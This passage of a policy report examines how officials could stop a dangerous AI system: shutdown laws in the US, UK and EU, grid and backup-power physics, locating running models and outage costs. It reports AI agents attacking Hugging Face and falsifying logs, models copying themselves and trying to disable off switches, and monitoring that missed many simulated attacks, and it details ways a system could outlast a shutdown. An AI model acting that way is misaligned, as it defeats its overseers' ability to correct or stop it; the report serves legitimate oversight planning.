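| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | Doubtful, without a shortage of electricity | Utility or grid operator | Same day |
| Federal Power Act, section 215A | Perhaps, if the agent threatens the grid's own computers | Utility, grid operator, possibly the data center | Same day |
| Defense Production Act | Doubtful | Colocation operator | Days |
| Emergency economic powers | No, without a foreign interest | Any US company | Same day |
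| Communications Act, wired networks | No, without a war or the threat of one | Network companies | Same day |
| State utility commission | Doubtful | Utility | Days to weeks |
| Texas governor's disaster powers | Perhaps | Owner of the site | Same day |
| Court order | Probably | Deploying firm, colocation operator, possibly the utility | Hours to days |

Colgan and colleagues' conclusion is fairly well supported. The fastest powers mostly require a shortage, a war or a foreign interest, and the two that might apply are untested. A court order has the broadest reach and can go to the colocation operator, who can switch off one tenant. But the evidence must persuade a judge, which is difficult if the agent has been falsifying its logs.

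### The American bills

The AI Kill Switch Act would replace this patchwork with an explicit power to order a shutdown. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Lieu's aim is to prevent "catastrophic harm," according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The most detailed account is Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026).

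DHS would have 90 days after the bill became law to write rules requiring covered companies to keep the ability to stop their AI systems. A system would be covered if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices and the company offering it to others had earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Companies would have to report serious incidents to DHS within 15 days. After consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials, DHS could order the company to slow the system down or shut it off. Penalties would be up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

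A company with the minimum annual revenue of $500 million would take in about $1.4 million a day, so the higher penalty would be ruinous. One with $50 billion would take in about $137 million a day and might be able to afford some delay. Either could presumably challenge the order in court under the general law on federal agencies, but disobeying it in the meantime would be an expensive risk.

The coverage rules leave out some of the most worrying cases. The revenue test is based on the previous year, so a powerful new model might be exempt for months, depending on whether it counts as a new system. To be covered, an incident must also happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" and involve a system that the company offers to others. The Hugging Face attack began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. Broadband Breakfast therefore questions whether the bill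 would cover the incident that inspired it. Even if it did, the three-day attack would have ended long before the 15-day reporting deadline.

The bill imposes duties on companies that offer AI systems. A cloud company with its own large model could be covered, but a utility, or a landlord that rents out space, would have no duties. In Colgan and colleagues' hypothetical, the mid-sized firm would almost certainly earn too little to be covered. The developer might earn enough, but it has no control over the firm's agent, so a DHS order to the developer would have no effect. This fits Colgan and colleagues' broader complaint that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would stop it.

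Two other bills have followed. Representative Tom Kean Jr. introduced an AI Emergency Button Act in the House on September 24, eight days after the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate bill of the same name. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* groups the House bill with proposals to make frontier developers able to cut off access to their models. Such proposals would again leave out hosts and utilities. The Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced on September 15, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for controlling AI agents.

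As of November 26, the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it to pass before the current Congress ends on January 3. If it fails, he will be in a better position to try again, because House Democrats have elected him caucus chair and will hold the majority in the new Congress.

States could also act. As introduced, a competing federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop them from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. A state law requiring data center operators to install shutdown equipment would seem to fall outside that list.

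### Britain's proposals for data centers

A British proposal from June 2026, new clause 12 to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, would bind the companies that run data centres. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, drafted it with help from ControlAI, a campaign group. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, more than ten members from several parties supported it.

The clause would not itself have created a shutdown power. As UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) sets out, it would have allowed later regulations to give the secretary of state, a senior minister, "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of a data center or of an AI system in one. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe three things:

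- Someone or something had compromised an important network or information system.
- An AI system used or deployed by a data center had caused or contributed to this.
- The compromise had a reasonable likelihood of contributing to large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

The minister could act whether the AI system was working autonomously or under a criminal's instructions. But the system had to be "used or deployed", which meant available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services. A firm's private hacking agent or an unreleased model in a developer's own test might not have qualified, so the clause had much the same gap as the American bill.

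It went much further on practical preparations. Regulations would have required data center operators to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, maintain a secure line to the minister, and hold regular drills. After a shutdown, an operator would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening. Failing to meet these requirements would have been a crime. If the minister reasonably believed that an operator was committing or about to commit this offense, officials could have closed the premises or turned off the systems themselves.

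The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days of ordering a shutdown and try to arrange a debate. An operator could have asked the High Court to cancel or change the requirements, or to award compensation. As drafted, the clause guaranteed this right only when officials stepped in to enforce the rules. An operator that promptly obeyed a mistaken direction might have had to rely on ordinary judicial review, where compensation is much harder to get. A better draft would give operators that comply at least the same rights.

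The clause gave utilities no role. The bill covers data centers with at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for its own needs, according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. In UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), Baroness Kidron proposed covering smaller sites if the regulator Ofcom thought an incident there could seriously affect the country. The Texas connection standards start at 75 megawatts, so the British bill would cover many more of the places where a trained model can run.

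The Commons debated the clause on June 16 along with many others. Sobel argued that having data centers in Britain allows the government to regulate them. According to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), members rejected a separate clause on digital sovereignty by 255 votes to 77. The bill went to the House of Lords without Sobel's shutdown power.

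In September the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed a similar amendment there, including a power to shut down data centers. In ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, he calls it a "vital safety net" against a runaway system. Mondaq reports that the government resisted, replying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off." That is a fair answer to anyone who expects a single switch to stop all AI, but it doesn't address a proposal to stop a particular system in a particular building.

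Part 4 of the bill may already offer the government part of what it needs. It would let ministers give directions to regulated companies, including data centers above the thresholds, in the interests of national security. A minister might try to use such a direction to stop an AI system. That power alone would not give the operator a tested switch or experience of using it, which Sobel's clause would have required.

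On October 19 the government introduced an AI clause of its own. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the stated aim is to understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from happening again. Later regulations would supply the details, after consultation with industry. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and make them run tests, with sanctions for refusing. A developer could come under the bill as a "critical supplier" if, for example, an energy company used its model. These powers to investigate and supervise might help with the detection problem at Hugging Face, but would not by themselves shut down any system.

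The bill is at report stage in the Lords, the last main opportunity to amend it there, according to Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. Smith expected peers to debate the government's clause on October 26. The bill would then need a third reading in the Lords, and the Commons would have to agree to the Lords' changes.

### What the EU can restrict

The EU's AI Act lets regulators take AI off the market. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots. It can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may first open a dialogue with the developer and accept binding commitments. A developer that refuses to comply can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

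National authorities have similar powers over particular AI systems, such as a tool that screens job applicants. They can order a company to fix or withdraw a dangerous system within at most 15 working days, and can provisionally ban it if the company does nothing. A recall comes close to a shutdown, because the act defines it to include disabling a system that customers are already using.

These are product-safety powers, and like most such powers they are slow to use. They bind the companies that develop, sell or use AI, and do not let the Commission order a utility or colocation operator to switch off a rack. The act also generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, so it would have been little use against OpenAI's agents in July.

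### Objections to a government shutdown power

A government could use shutdown powers against a company it disliked, or to silence an AI service during an election. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) argues that proposals leave it dangerously unclear who gives the order, what it shuts off and when it is justified. The June directive to Anthropic, which critics said came without a written standard, makes this worry harder to dismiss. Foreign customers could also lose access to services through a US kill switch for the cloud, a prospect that worried 74 percent of respondents in a survey by the software company Proton, cited by ITPro.

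Supporters can answer much of this with better drafting. Sobel's clause had a fairly high threshold for harm, a report to Parliament and a role for the High Court. Congress could go further and make every order expire after, say, 72 hours unless a judge renewed it. An abusive order could still do a lot of damage in three days. But without a defined power, an official may be tempted to stretch an old one, as Truman did, and the company would have no procedure to rely on.

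Another objection is that a kill switch would make people feel safer than they were. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that advanced AI systems run across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull. Semafor reports that AI models have already been caught copying themselves, hiding their motives and trying to disable an off switch. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that officials would have to find every copy before they could shut a system down. These are good reasons not to rely solely on the power to order a shutdown, but weaker reasons not to have it, since some dangerous systems will be on known machines. Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, argues more modestly that a kill switch would set a minimum standard for developers.

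Shutting down a popular model would also hurt people who had done nothing wrong. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warned in ITPro that businesses could lose essential software overnight, and small companies are more likely to depend on a single model. A simple calculation connects this cost to the doubts about effectiveness. A shutdown is worth ordering if

*p × q × H > C*

where *p* is the probability that the emergency is real, *q* is the chance that the shutdown works, *H* is the harm it would prevent, and *C* is the cost of the disruption. Suppose the harm is $10 billion and the disruption costs $500 million. If the shutdown has an even chance of working, officials should order it when they are more than 10 percent sure of the emergency. If it has only a 1 in 10 chance, they should be more than 50 percent sure. Drills and shutdown equipment therefore do more than save time.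 They let officials act on weaker evidence, which is often all they will have in the first hours.

Targeting a smaller part of the system reduces *C*. Stopping the 48 chips in the earlier example would cost about $2,300 a day in rent at two dollars per chip-hour, plus whatever their users lost. This is another advantage of sending the order to the data center operator instead of the utility.

### How to settle it

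Published legal opinions could resolve some of the legal uncertainty. The Justice Department could issue one on whether section 215A covers a data center whose tenant's AI agent is attacking the grid, and whether the Defense Production Act allows officials to displace a customer's work. State attorneys general could issue opinions on governors' disaster powers. These opinions would not bind a court, but a utility's lawyers could consult them before an emergency.

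An exercise would answer the practical questions. A willing colocation operator could host a harmless test agent, and officials could try to stop it using only their existing powers. They would record how long it took to detect the agent, trace it to a rack, obtain an order and carry it out. The developer would cooperate in some trials and refuse or be unreachable in others. The government could ask a retired judge to rule on a mock application, with lawyers for the tenant arguing against it.

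The exercise would show which delay Congress should try to shorten. In the Hugging Face incident, nine days passed before OpenAI identified its own agents. If a court order had then taken another two days, a law that cut those two days to two hours would have shortened the response from 11 days to about nine. If the exercise produced similar times, Congress could save more time by speeding up incident reporting than by creating an explicit power to order shutdowns. The case for that power would be much stronger if officials traced the agent within an hour and then spent two days looking for someone with authority to stop it.

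## Whether cutting grid power stops a data center

If a utility immediately obeyed a lawful order to disconnect a data center, the machines inside would very probably keep running. The batteries and generators that power a site through storm outages work just as well when a government orders the disconnection. How long they could keep the site running depends mostly on fuel.

### The first seconds and minutes

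When grid power stops, a data center's uninterruptible power supply takes over. In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Amazon engineer Shalin Savalia, giving personal views, describes a switch that acts within a fraction of one cycle of the alternating current. A full cycle lasts a sixtieth of a second in the United States, so the computers keep running.

Backup power equipment varies between data centers. *Incident Review*, published in January 2025 by NERC, the North American grid reliability body, describes central battery units of 2 to 5 megawatts and small ones of 3 to 4 kilowatts inside the racks. Other sites use a heavy flywheel to keep a generator turning while a diesel engine starts.

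The batteries only have to last until the generators are ready. Agee writes in *Right-Sizing UPS Runtime for the Modern Data Center* that the usual battery runtime has fallen from 30 minutes in 2010 to about five. According to a University of Texas at Arlington textbook, diesel generators often start within 10 to 20 seconds. Mission Critical, a trade magazine, gives 10 to 30 seconds as the typical requirement, so a battery that runs for five minutes lasts ten times as long as the slowest of these starts.

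The handover from batteries to generators can still fail. The equipment maker ABB describes a 2012 storm that cut grid power to an Amazon data center. The batteries ran down after about seven minutes, and the generators took another ten to stabilize. Service was out for 20 minutes, and the generators then ran without trouble for more than 30 hours. A grid cut might therefore stop an AI system briefly, by luck. But servers often restart by themselves when power returns, so someone would have to act during the outage to keep the system off.

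### Fuel

Published figures for fuel storage are poor. *Diesel vs Gas Generator*, a comparison on bfrfranco's personal website, gives 24 to 72 hours or more for diesel. BloombergNEF analyst Nathalie Limandibhratha says there is no consensus on how much fuel a site needs, according to e-mc2.gr's *Data Centers’ Use of Diesel Generators for Backup Power Is Commonplace—and Problematic*. She adds that new Texas rules have led some business leaders to consider 50 to 100 hours.

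As an illustration, take a site that draws 100 megawatts and runs entirely on diesel:

*100 megawatts × 24 hours = 2,400 megawatt-hours a day*

*2,400,000 kilowatt-hours × 0.27 liters ≈ 650,000 liters a day*

The figure of 0.27 liters is based on generators turning about 37 percent of the fuel's energy into electricity, within the 30 to 40 percent range that UTA gives. If a road tanker carries 34,000 liters, the site needs about 19 deliveries a day, or one every 75 minutes. A 500-megawatt site would need one every 15 minutes. Enchanted Rock's *Refueling Diesel* calls resupply on that scale nearly impossible. The company sells gas generators, so it has a reason to criticize diesel, but these delivery rates support its claim.

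After the first day or two, control over fuel deliveries matters more than control over grid power. Officials who could turn fuel trucks away at the gate would have a fair chance of stopping a large site within a few days.

This assumes that the operator tries to keep everything running. An operator determined to protect one AI system could switch off the rest of the building to save fuel. If the 100-megawatt site started with enough diesel for 48 hours, or 4,800 megawatt-hours, it could run a 45-megawatt training job for more than four days. It could run a 1-megawatt system for about 200 days, if staff could move fuel between tanks and keep the generators running efficiently. The 48 chips in the earlier example use only 0.07 megawatts. A grid cut is therefore least useful against an uncooperative operator running a small copy of a finished model.

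### Data centers that have already left the grid

Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site backup kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. At least four such events have occurred in Virginia since 2024.

On July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a transmission line. According to NERC, repeated automatic attempts to restore the line caused six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each lasted less than a tenth of a second and pulled the local voltage down to between 25 and 40 percent of normal. The data centers' own controls then switched them to backup power, which removed about 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid without the utility's equipment disconnecting any of it.

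Many of those controls count voltage dips and, after three within a minute, typically switch the site to backup power until someone switches it back by hand. The National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US government laboratory, reports that many data centers use such a scheme. Around 1,260 megawatts of load disconnected from the grid on the third dip and stayed off for hours.

A similar event in February 2025 removed about 1,500 megawatts of demand. The largest came at 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, when a mechanical failure took another line in northern Virginia out of service. PJM reports that data centers using 2,970 megawatts dropped off the grid first. The loss of that demand raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts to drop off. Total demand on PJM's grid fell from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts, and operators needed nine minutes to bring supply and demand back within limits.

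These three events are strong evidence that the switch to backup power works on a very large scale without preparation. They are weaker evidence about a long cut, because the sites could return to the grid. A substation fire in Loudoun County in the summer of 2025 is a closer parallel. Citing Virginia's environmental regulator, Gottlieb reports in *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES* that data centers served by the substation used backup power for several days. But nobody was trying to stop those sites from refueling.

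### What a sudden cut does to everyone else

When a large customer disconnects from the grid, power plants keep producing as much as before for a few seconds, and the surplus energy makes their turbines spin faster. The grid's frequency depends on turbine speed, so it rises above the normal 60 hertz. Voltage rises too, because lines that carry less current lose less voltage.

A standard formula gives the initial rise in frequency, in hertz per second:

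*rate of rise = f × L ÷ (2 × E)*

Here *f* is the normal frequency, *L* is the lost demand in megawatts, and *E* is the energy stored in the grid's spinning machines, in megawatt-seconds. If *E* is 200,000, a plausible figure for Texas, losing 3,200 megawatts would raise the frequency by about 0.5 hertz in the first second, while losing 100 megawatts would raise it by only 0.015 hertz. The eastern US grid has far more spinning machinery, which is why its frequency peaked at only 60.047 hertz in the 2024 event. Local voltage rose to 7 percent above normal, and operators had to switch off equipment that was raising it.

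Power plants disconnect to avoid damage if frequency or voltage goes too high, and a surplus can then turn into a blackout. WSJ's *A New Threat to Power Grids* (2026) explains that a larger drop in demand makes it harder to take enough supply offline before power plants are damaged. Texas risks cascading outages when more than 3,200 megawatts of computing load in one area could drop out together, according to ERCOT's *NOGRR Comments* (2026). ERCOT's *Results of Final Ad Hoc Interim VRT Assessment for Large Loads* (2026) identifies four groups of large customers that could exceed this limit if they used their full approved capacity. In June, all four were operating below it.

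An order to disconnect one data center is therefore unlikely to endanger the grid. Even the largest AI site on Epoch AI's list has only about a third of that capacity, and a grid operator with a few minutes' warning could turn down power plants first. Disconnecting every large data center in a region at once would be much more dangerous and could black out hospitals. Officials would have to disconnect the sites in stages, which would give an AI system more time to move elsewhere.

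### The new rules for large computing loads

Regulators have responded by trying to stop data centers from leaving the grid so readily. Under rules in ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026), in force since August 1, a large computing site in Texas must stay connected through short voltage dips:

| Voltage during the dip, as a share of normal | Minimum time the site must stay connected |
|---|---|
| 80 to 90 percent | 2 seconds |
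| 50 to 80 percent | 0.5 seconds |
| 35 to 50 percent | 0.25 seconds |
| Below 35 percent | 0.15 seconds |

The site may use less power during a deep dip, but must return to at least 90 percent of its earlier consumption within two seconds of the voltage recovering. Every dip in the 2024 event was short enough that these rules would have required a site to stay connected. Existing sites are mostly exempt, as are projects that had signed agreements, made the necessary payments and met some other conditions by November 14, 2025.

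The Texas rules also let ERCOT make a site disconnect if the site fails the matching requirements for changes in frequency and ERCOT sees an imminent risk to the grid. The disconnection lasts until the owner proves that it can comply.

National rules are further behind. On July 16, the federal energy regulator, FERC (2026), ordered NERC to file reliability standards for computing loads by December 31. PJM says this first phase will leave out requirements to stay connected, and it expects those in 2027. Texas RE's *Large Load Risk* reports that a draft NERC paper recommends the Texas rules as a starting point.

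Some of the information that grid planners want would also help officials plan a shutdown. NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), which is not backed by penalties, recommends that planners collect each site's battery settings and details of its on-site generation. It also recommends recording whether the site does AI training, inference or cryptocurrency mining, because they affect the grid differently. PJM has proposed a registry that would show where large users are and whether they brought their own power supply, according to Spotlight PA (2026).

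None of these measures would make it easier to stop a data center by cutting its power. They should make sites less likely to leave the grid by accident, but they allow sites to keep their generators for when the grid fails. PJM's proposal would even let PJM order large users to switch to backup generators during a grid emergency.

### Sites with their own power plants

A utility cannot cut power to a data center that never connected to the grid. Many such sites are planned, but few are operating yet. *White House wins pledge from tech firms* (Buntz, 2026) cites a count by the research firm Cleanview of 46 planned US data centers that intended to supply their own electricity, with a combined capacity of about 56 gigawatts, roughly 30 percent of all planned capacity. By July 2026 Cleanview counted 59 projects with on-site power, totaling about 90 gigawatts, but Axios' *Future of Energy* reports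 that only four were operating and six were under construction.

Many of the rest may never be built, or may end up on the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that investors are unsure whether off-grid sites will be reliable. Still, a lot of money is going into them. In March, seven technology companies pledged to build, bring or buy the power for their data centers, though that power need not be on site. TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* reports that Anthropic is investing $3.4 billion in on-site gas turbines.

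A data center that leaves the grid can still be subject to outside control through its fuel supply. Pipeline gas can run turbines indefinitely, but few sites store much gas, so the turbines stop soon after deliveries do unless they can burn a second fuel. Closing a single valve might shut down an off-grid gas site faster than opening a breaker could shut down a grid-connected site with two days of diesel. To shut down a site with both a grid connection and its own power plant, officials would need to cut off both. MacCarthy and Klaus, in *What the New Congress Needs to Do Now on AI Data Centers*, want Congress to address how to regulate these mixed sites, among other unresolved questions.

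Some legislators want less regulation of off-grid power. Senator Tom Cotton's DATA Act, introduced in January 2026, would exempt suppliers from federal electricity regulation if they served new customers and stayed physically separate from the grid. New Hampshire passed a law in 2025 that frees off-grid providers from most state utility regulation. Supporters expect such laws to get power to new sites sooner without raising other customers' bills. But a government that planned to control AI through utilities could not reach these sites that way, and would need a law that applied to the data center itself or to its gas supplier.

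### Shutting down from inside the building

Unlike the utility, people inside the building can cut the power after it has passed through the batteries. The table compares the main methods. The times are rough engineering estimates for cases where staff are present and know which machines to stop.

| Method | Who controls it | Time to take effect | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orderly shutdown through software | Tenant or cloud company | Minutes | An AI system that controls the software could interfere |
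| Switching off the breakers for particular racks | Data center operator, sometimes the tenant | Seconds per rack | Unsaved work on those machines |
| Emergency power-off for a whole room | Operator's staff or firefighters | About a second | Every tenant in the room loses power; data may be lost and some machines may not restart |
| Stopping the cooling | Data center operator | Minutes, or much longer for lightly used machines | Overheating, with an unpredictable result |
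| Opening the grid connection | Utility | Seconds to open, then hours or days to have any effect | Backup power keeps the machines running |

An emergency power-off is a button or switch that cuts all power to the computers in a room, including power from their batteries, mainly to protect firefighters. Not every data center has one, partly because a single accidental press can take hundreds of customers offline. In a building without one, staff would have to prevent the generators from starting and then open the breakers between the batteries and the racks. If they opened only the main grid breaker, the building would switch to backup power, just as it would if the utility cut the supply.

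Turning off the cooling is a poor substitute for cutting power. Suppose a rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips gives off 132 kilowatts of heat and its pumps stop with 100 liters of water in the cooling loop. The water would warm by about 0.3 degrees Celsius per second, or 30 degrees in about a minute and a half. The chips would slow down to prevent damage and then switch off. But a few lightly used machines in a large, cool room might run for hours.

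An abrupt shutdown or a careless restart can do lasting damage to a data center. In May 2017 an engineer cut the power at a British Airways data center near Heathrow. Willie Walsh, who ran the airline's parent company, said the uncontrolled return of power had physically damaged the servers. The outage stranded about 75,000 passengers. An AI training run usually loses much less when the power fails, because developers save its progress regularly and can resume from the last saved copy.

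Those saved copies are also a danger in an AI emergency. Cutting power does not erase a model's weights from disk, so the same system could start again when the electricity returns. Staff would have to lock the breakers open and keep the machines disconnected from the network until someone had examined them.

All of this is much easier with the operator's help. If the operator refuses, officials would have to enter the building with electricians who can find the right breakers among hundreds. The officials would need accurate electrical drawings, which the operator has but they may not.

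### A supervised shutdown drill

No operator appears to have published a timed test of a complete shutdown at a large AI site. The closest existing practice is testing new sites before they open. NERC recommends that, where possible, transmission owners test a site at full load and at no load with its computing equipment installed and running. A shutdown drill could take place during these tests, before any hospital or bank depends on the machines.

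The operator would run a harmless AI system on known racks, and the utility would disconnect the site from the grid at an agreed time. Observers would record which machines lost power, how many generators started, and how quickly the site burned fuel at several levels of demand. Staff would then shut the building down from inside. On another day, outside electricians would try to shut it down using the drawings, without help from staff. The operator would then restore power while keeping the test system off, and count the machines that failed to restart.

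At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, a 100-megawatt site can power about 71,000 chips. At the two dollars per chip-hour assumed earlier, an eight-hour drill would cost about $1.1 million in lost rent, plus any damage. That is small compared with the cost of building such a site. But one drill would not be enough, because a gas-powered campus could behave very differently from a colocation building with diesel generators.

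The attempt by outside electricians would be the most informative part. If they could cut power to the right racks in ten minutes, officials would have little reason to cut off the grid supply. If they needed a day, officials might reasonably disconnect the site and stop its fuel deliveries while the electricians worked.

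## Whether the right machines can be found and stopped alone

Even if electricians can open the right breakers in ten minutes, they need to know which building to enter. During a large training run, officials could probably find the building from permits, satellite images and power contracts. A finished model is much harder to find, and it may share a building with a bank's payment system, which cutting the power could also interrupt.

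### Finding a running model

The 32,000 chips in the earlier training example could run about 4,000 copies of a finished model, if each copy fits on an eight-chip server. Those servers could be in 4,000 different buildings, and from the outside each would look like any other busy server.

Researchers struggle to track even the largest data centers. CBS News' *Largest data centers in the U.S. use as much electricity as some* reports that a Harvard team took two years to analyze the electricity use and carbon emissions of 403 very large US data centers. More than twice as many now operate, and companies are planning or developing another 2,000. The 403 sites used 82 terawatt-hours in a year, an average of about 23 megawatts each, enough to run roughly 2,000 eight-chip servers. The study measured energy and emissions, so it would not help anyone find a particular model.

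Regulators can also miss equipment much bigger than a server. New Jersey fined a data center $1.1 million after a drone revealed 62 gas generators without permits (Hale, 2026, *New Jersey hits data center with 'record' $1.1m fine after drone exposes*). Drone photographs cannot show what a chip is computing.

Officials may also have to find an AI agent's harness, the software that passes tasks to the model and acts on its answers. The harness may run on different computers from the model. In USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, the law professor Thinh Nguyen argues that officials must stop the harness, because it can work with a different model. He thinks that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee success. That seems too pessimistic for an agent that relies on commercial models, since the companies serving those models can close the agent's accounts once they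 identify them.

### Who knows what in the leased-space case

In Colgan and colleagues' hypothetical case, a firm runs an agent built on a licensed model in leased colocation space. Several parties have useful information, but none has enough to stop the agent.

A hospital might notice strange logins, or demands for money that the agent presents as consulting fees. The hospital's records would show which internet addresses the connections came from, but not necessarily that an AI system made them. The developer knows which firm holds the license, but cannot control the agent.

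The deploying firm knows which racks it leases and could have them switched off within minutes, but it has no reason to because the logs were falsified. The colocation operator could also cut power to them, but has no reason to suspect this tenant. The utility sees only the site's total demand, which hardly changes.

To connect these pieces, an investigator would start with the hospital's records and ask a network company who was using the addresses. If the answer was the deploying firm, the investigator would ask it where it kept its machines, then ask the colocation operator which racks they were in. Each company might want a court order before answering. If each of the three inquiries took 12 hours, the search would take a day and a half, and the agent might have moved on to other victims by then.

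A know-your-customer check would not have prevented this. The agent creates new credentials under the firm's own verified billing account, so the provider would find a real company that pays its bills. Its records would still be useful once investigators had an account to look up, but they might not reveal everything the agent could use, because nobody has a complete list of its credentials.

Better monitoring by the firm might expose the agent earlier, but monitoring is far from reliable even at a leading developer. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring ten times against 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed half of the attacks all ten times and caught only eight every time. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so the results do not show how often monitoring fails in ordinary use.

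A government might also take a long time to realize that AI agents were behind an attack. *Infinite Potential*, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, describes an exercise that RAND, a research organization, designed so that players learn this only after about a week of game time.

### One server in a 100-megawatt site

Even if investigators find the building, the system they want to stop may use only a small share of its power. A server with eight H100 chips draws about 10 kilowatts, and for illustration it can be assumed to run one copy of a large model. At a site that draws 100 megawatts, that server accounts for 0.01 percent of the power. Cutting off the site to stop that one server would also stop thousands of unrelated workloads.

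The table shows how much more precise officials could be if they knew more. The sizes of the rack, leased area and room are also illustrative.

| What officials switch off | Power they stop | Target's share of that power | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server | 10 kW | 100% | The exact machine |
| One rack of four servers | 40 kW | 25% | The rack |
| Everything the tenant leases | 200 kW | 5% | The tenant's name |
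| One room | 2 MW | 0.5% | The room |
| The whole site | 100 MW | 0.01% | The address |

The tenant's name is probably the most useful thing to know. The colocation operator can use it to look up the tenant's racks, and switching those off doesn't affect the other tenants. Officials who know only the address have to either shut down the whole site or leave it all running.

Software can stop AI systems more selectively than a circuit breaker can. Axios describes a product from the software company MuleSoft that can halt a single request, one agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials the agent needs. The product would be less useful in the leased-space case, where the agent has credentials that nobody knows about.

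Another option is to build the control into the chips. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would work only with a valid authorization. Officials could then stop selected chips without cutting power to the building. They would still have to know which chips to stop. The think tank also acknowledged that existing versions of the technology would need to be made harder to bypass. Chips already in use would presumably keep working without authorization.

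### What outages have cost the neighbors

The closest precedent for cutting off a whole site came in October 2022, when a battery caught fire in a colocation data center in Pangyo, near Seoul. The operator cut power to the entire building so that firefighters could safely use water. Kakao, which runs South Korea's most popular messaging app, had about 32,000 servers there and took more than five days to restore all its services. Kakao estimated the cost at about 40 billion won, or roughly $28 million. Naver, another tenant, recovered much sooner because it could run more of its services from other sites.

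Other outages have hit hospitals, banks and public services directly.

| Outage | Cause | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Guy's and St Thomas' hospitals, London, July 2022 | Cooling failed at two data centers in a heat wave | Staff worked on paper, and full recovery took weeks. Extra technology costs were about £1.4 million |
| DBS and Citibank, Singapore, October 2023 | Cooling failed at a colocation data center | About 2.5 million payment and cash machine transactions failed |
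| South Korean government, September 2025 | Battery fire at a state data center | About 700 public systems went down, and officials lost 858 terabytes of files |
| AWS customers, October 2025 | Software fault in the Northern Virginia cloud region | British banks and the UK tax authority had problems. An early estimate put insured losses at $38 million to $581 million |

The South Korean fire destroyed only 96 systems, but hundreds of public services stopped because staff shut down most of the other systems at the site to protect them. In Singapore, both banks had backup data centers, but technical problems prevented them from switching over fully. Officials planning a shutdown therefore shouldn't assume that a hospital with a second site will keep working normally.

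These figures leave out most of what customers lost, and none includes the cost of delayed medical treatment. They suggest that the $500 million shutdown cost assumed earlier is high for an ordinary site, though perhaps not for a large cloud region. Advance warning could reduce the cost, since a hospital that knows its records will be unavailable in an hour can at least print its medication lists.

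Not knowing where the system is running multiplies the cost of a shutdown. Under the earlier rule, a shutdown is worth ordering if its expected benefit exceeds its cost. Suppose officials are 50 percent sure of the emergency, cutting off the right site has a 50 percent chance of working, the harm is $10 billion, and each site costs $500 million to cut off. With one known site, the expected benefit is $2.5 billion, or five times the cost. If the system is equally likely to be at any of ten sites, the expected benefit of cutting off all ten is still $2.5 billion, but the cost is $5 billion, or twice the benefit.

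On these numbers, officials could justify cutting off at most four candidate sites, since at five the cost equals the benefit. If they could instead switch off individual suspected tenants, at a cost of $5 million each, they could justify almost 500 such shutoffs. A precise method of stopping machines can therefore partly make up for not knowing exactly where the system is.

### When stopping one site helps

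Stopping a site is most useful when the site hosts one owner's training run and has no other tenants. In the earlier example, a day without power would cost the owner about $1.5 million in chip rental and would not disrupt any hospitals.

| Case | Would stopping one site help? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Training run, one owner, one site | Yes | The owner can resume from a saved copy |
| Licensed model on leased racks at a known address | Yes | Other tenants suffer unless someone can pick out the racks |
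| Popular chatbot running at many sites | Very little | The other sites keep serving it |
| Model running at a foreign site | Only if the foreign government or operator cooperates | US officials cannot order the local utility to act |
| Model with openly published weights | Only against the copy at that site | Nobody knows how many other copies exist |

Popular commercial chatbots already normally run across multiple data centers, as Claude and ChatGPT do, according to Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026). An order to the developer would usually stop them more completely than any power cut, and with less disruption to other services, provided the developer still controls the model.

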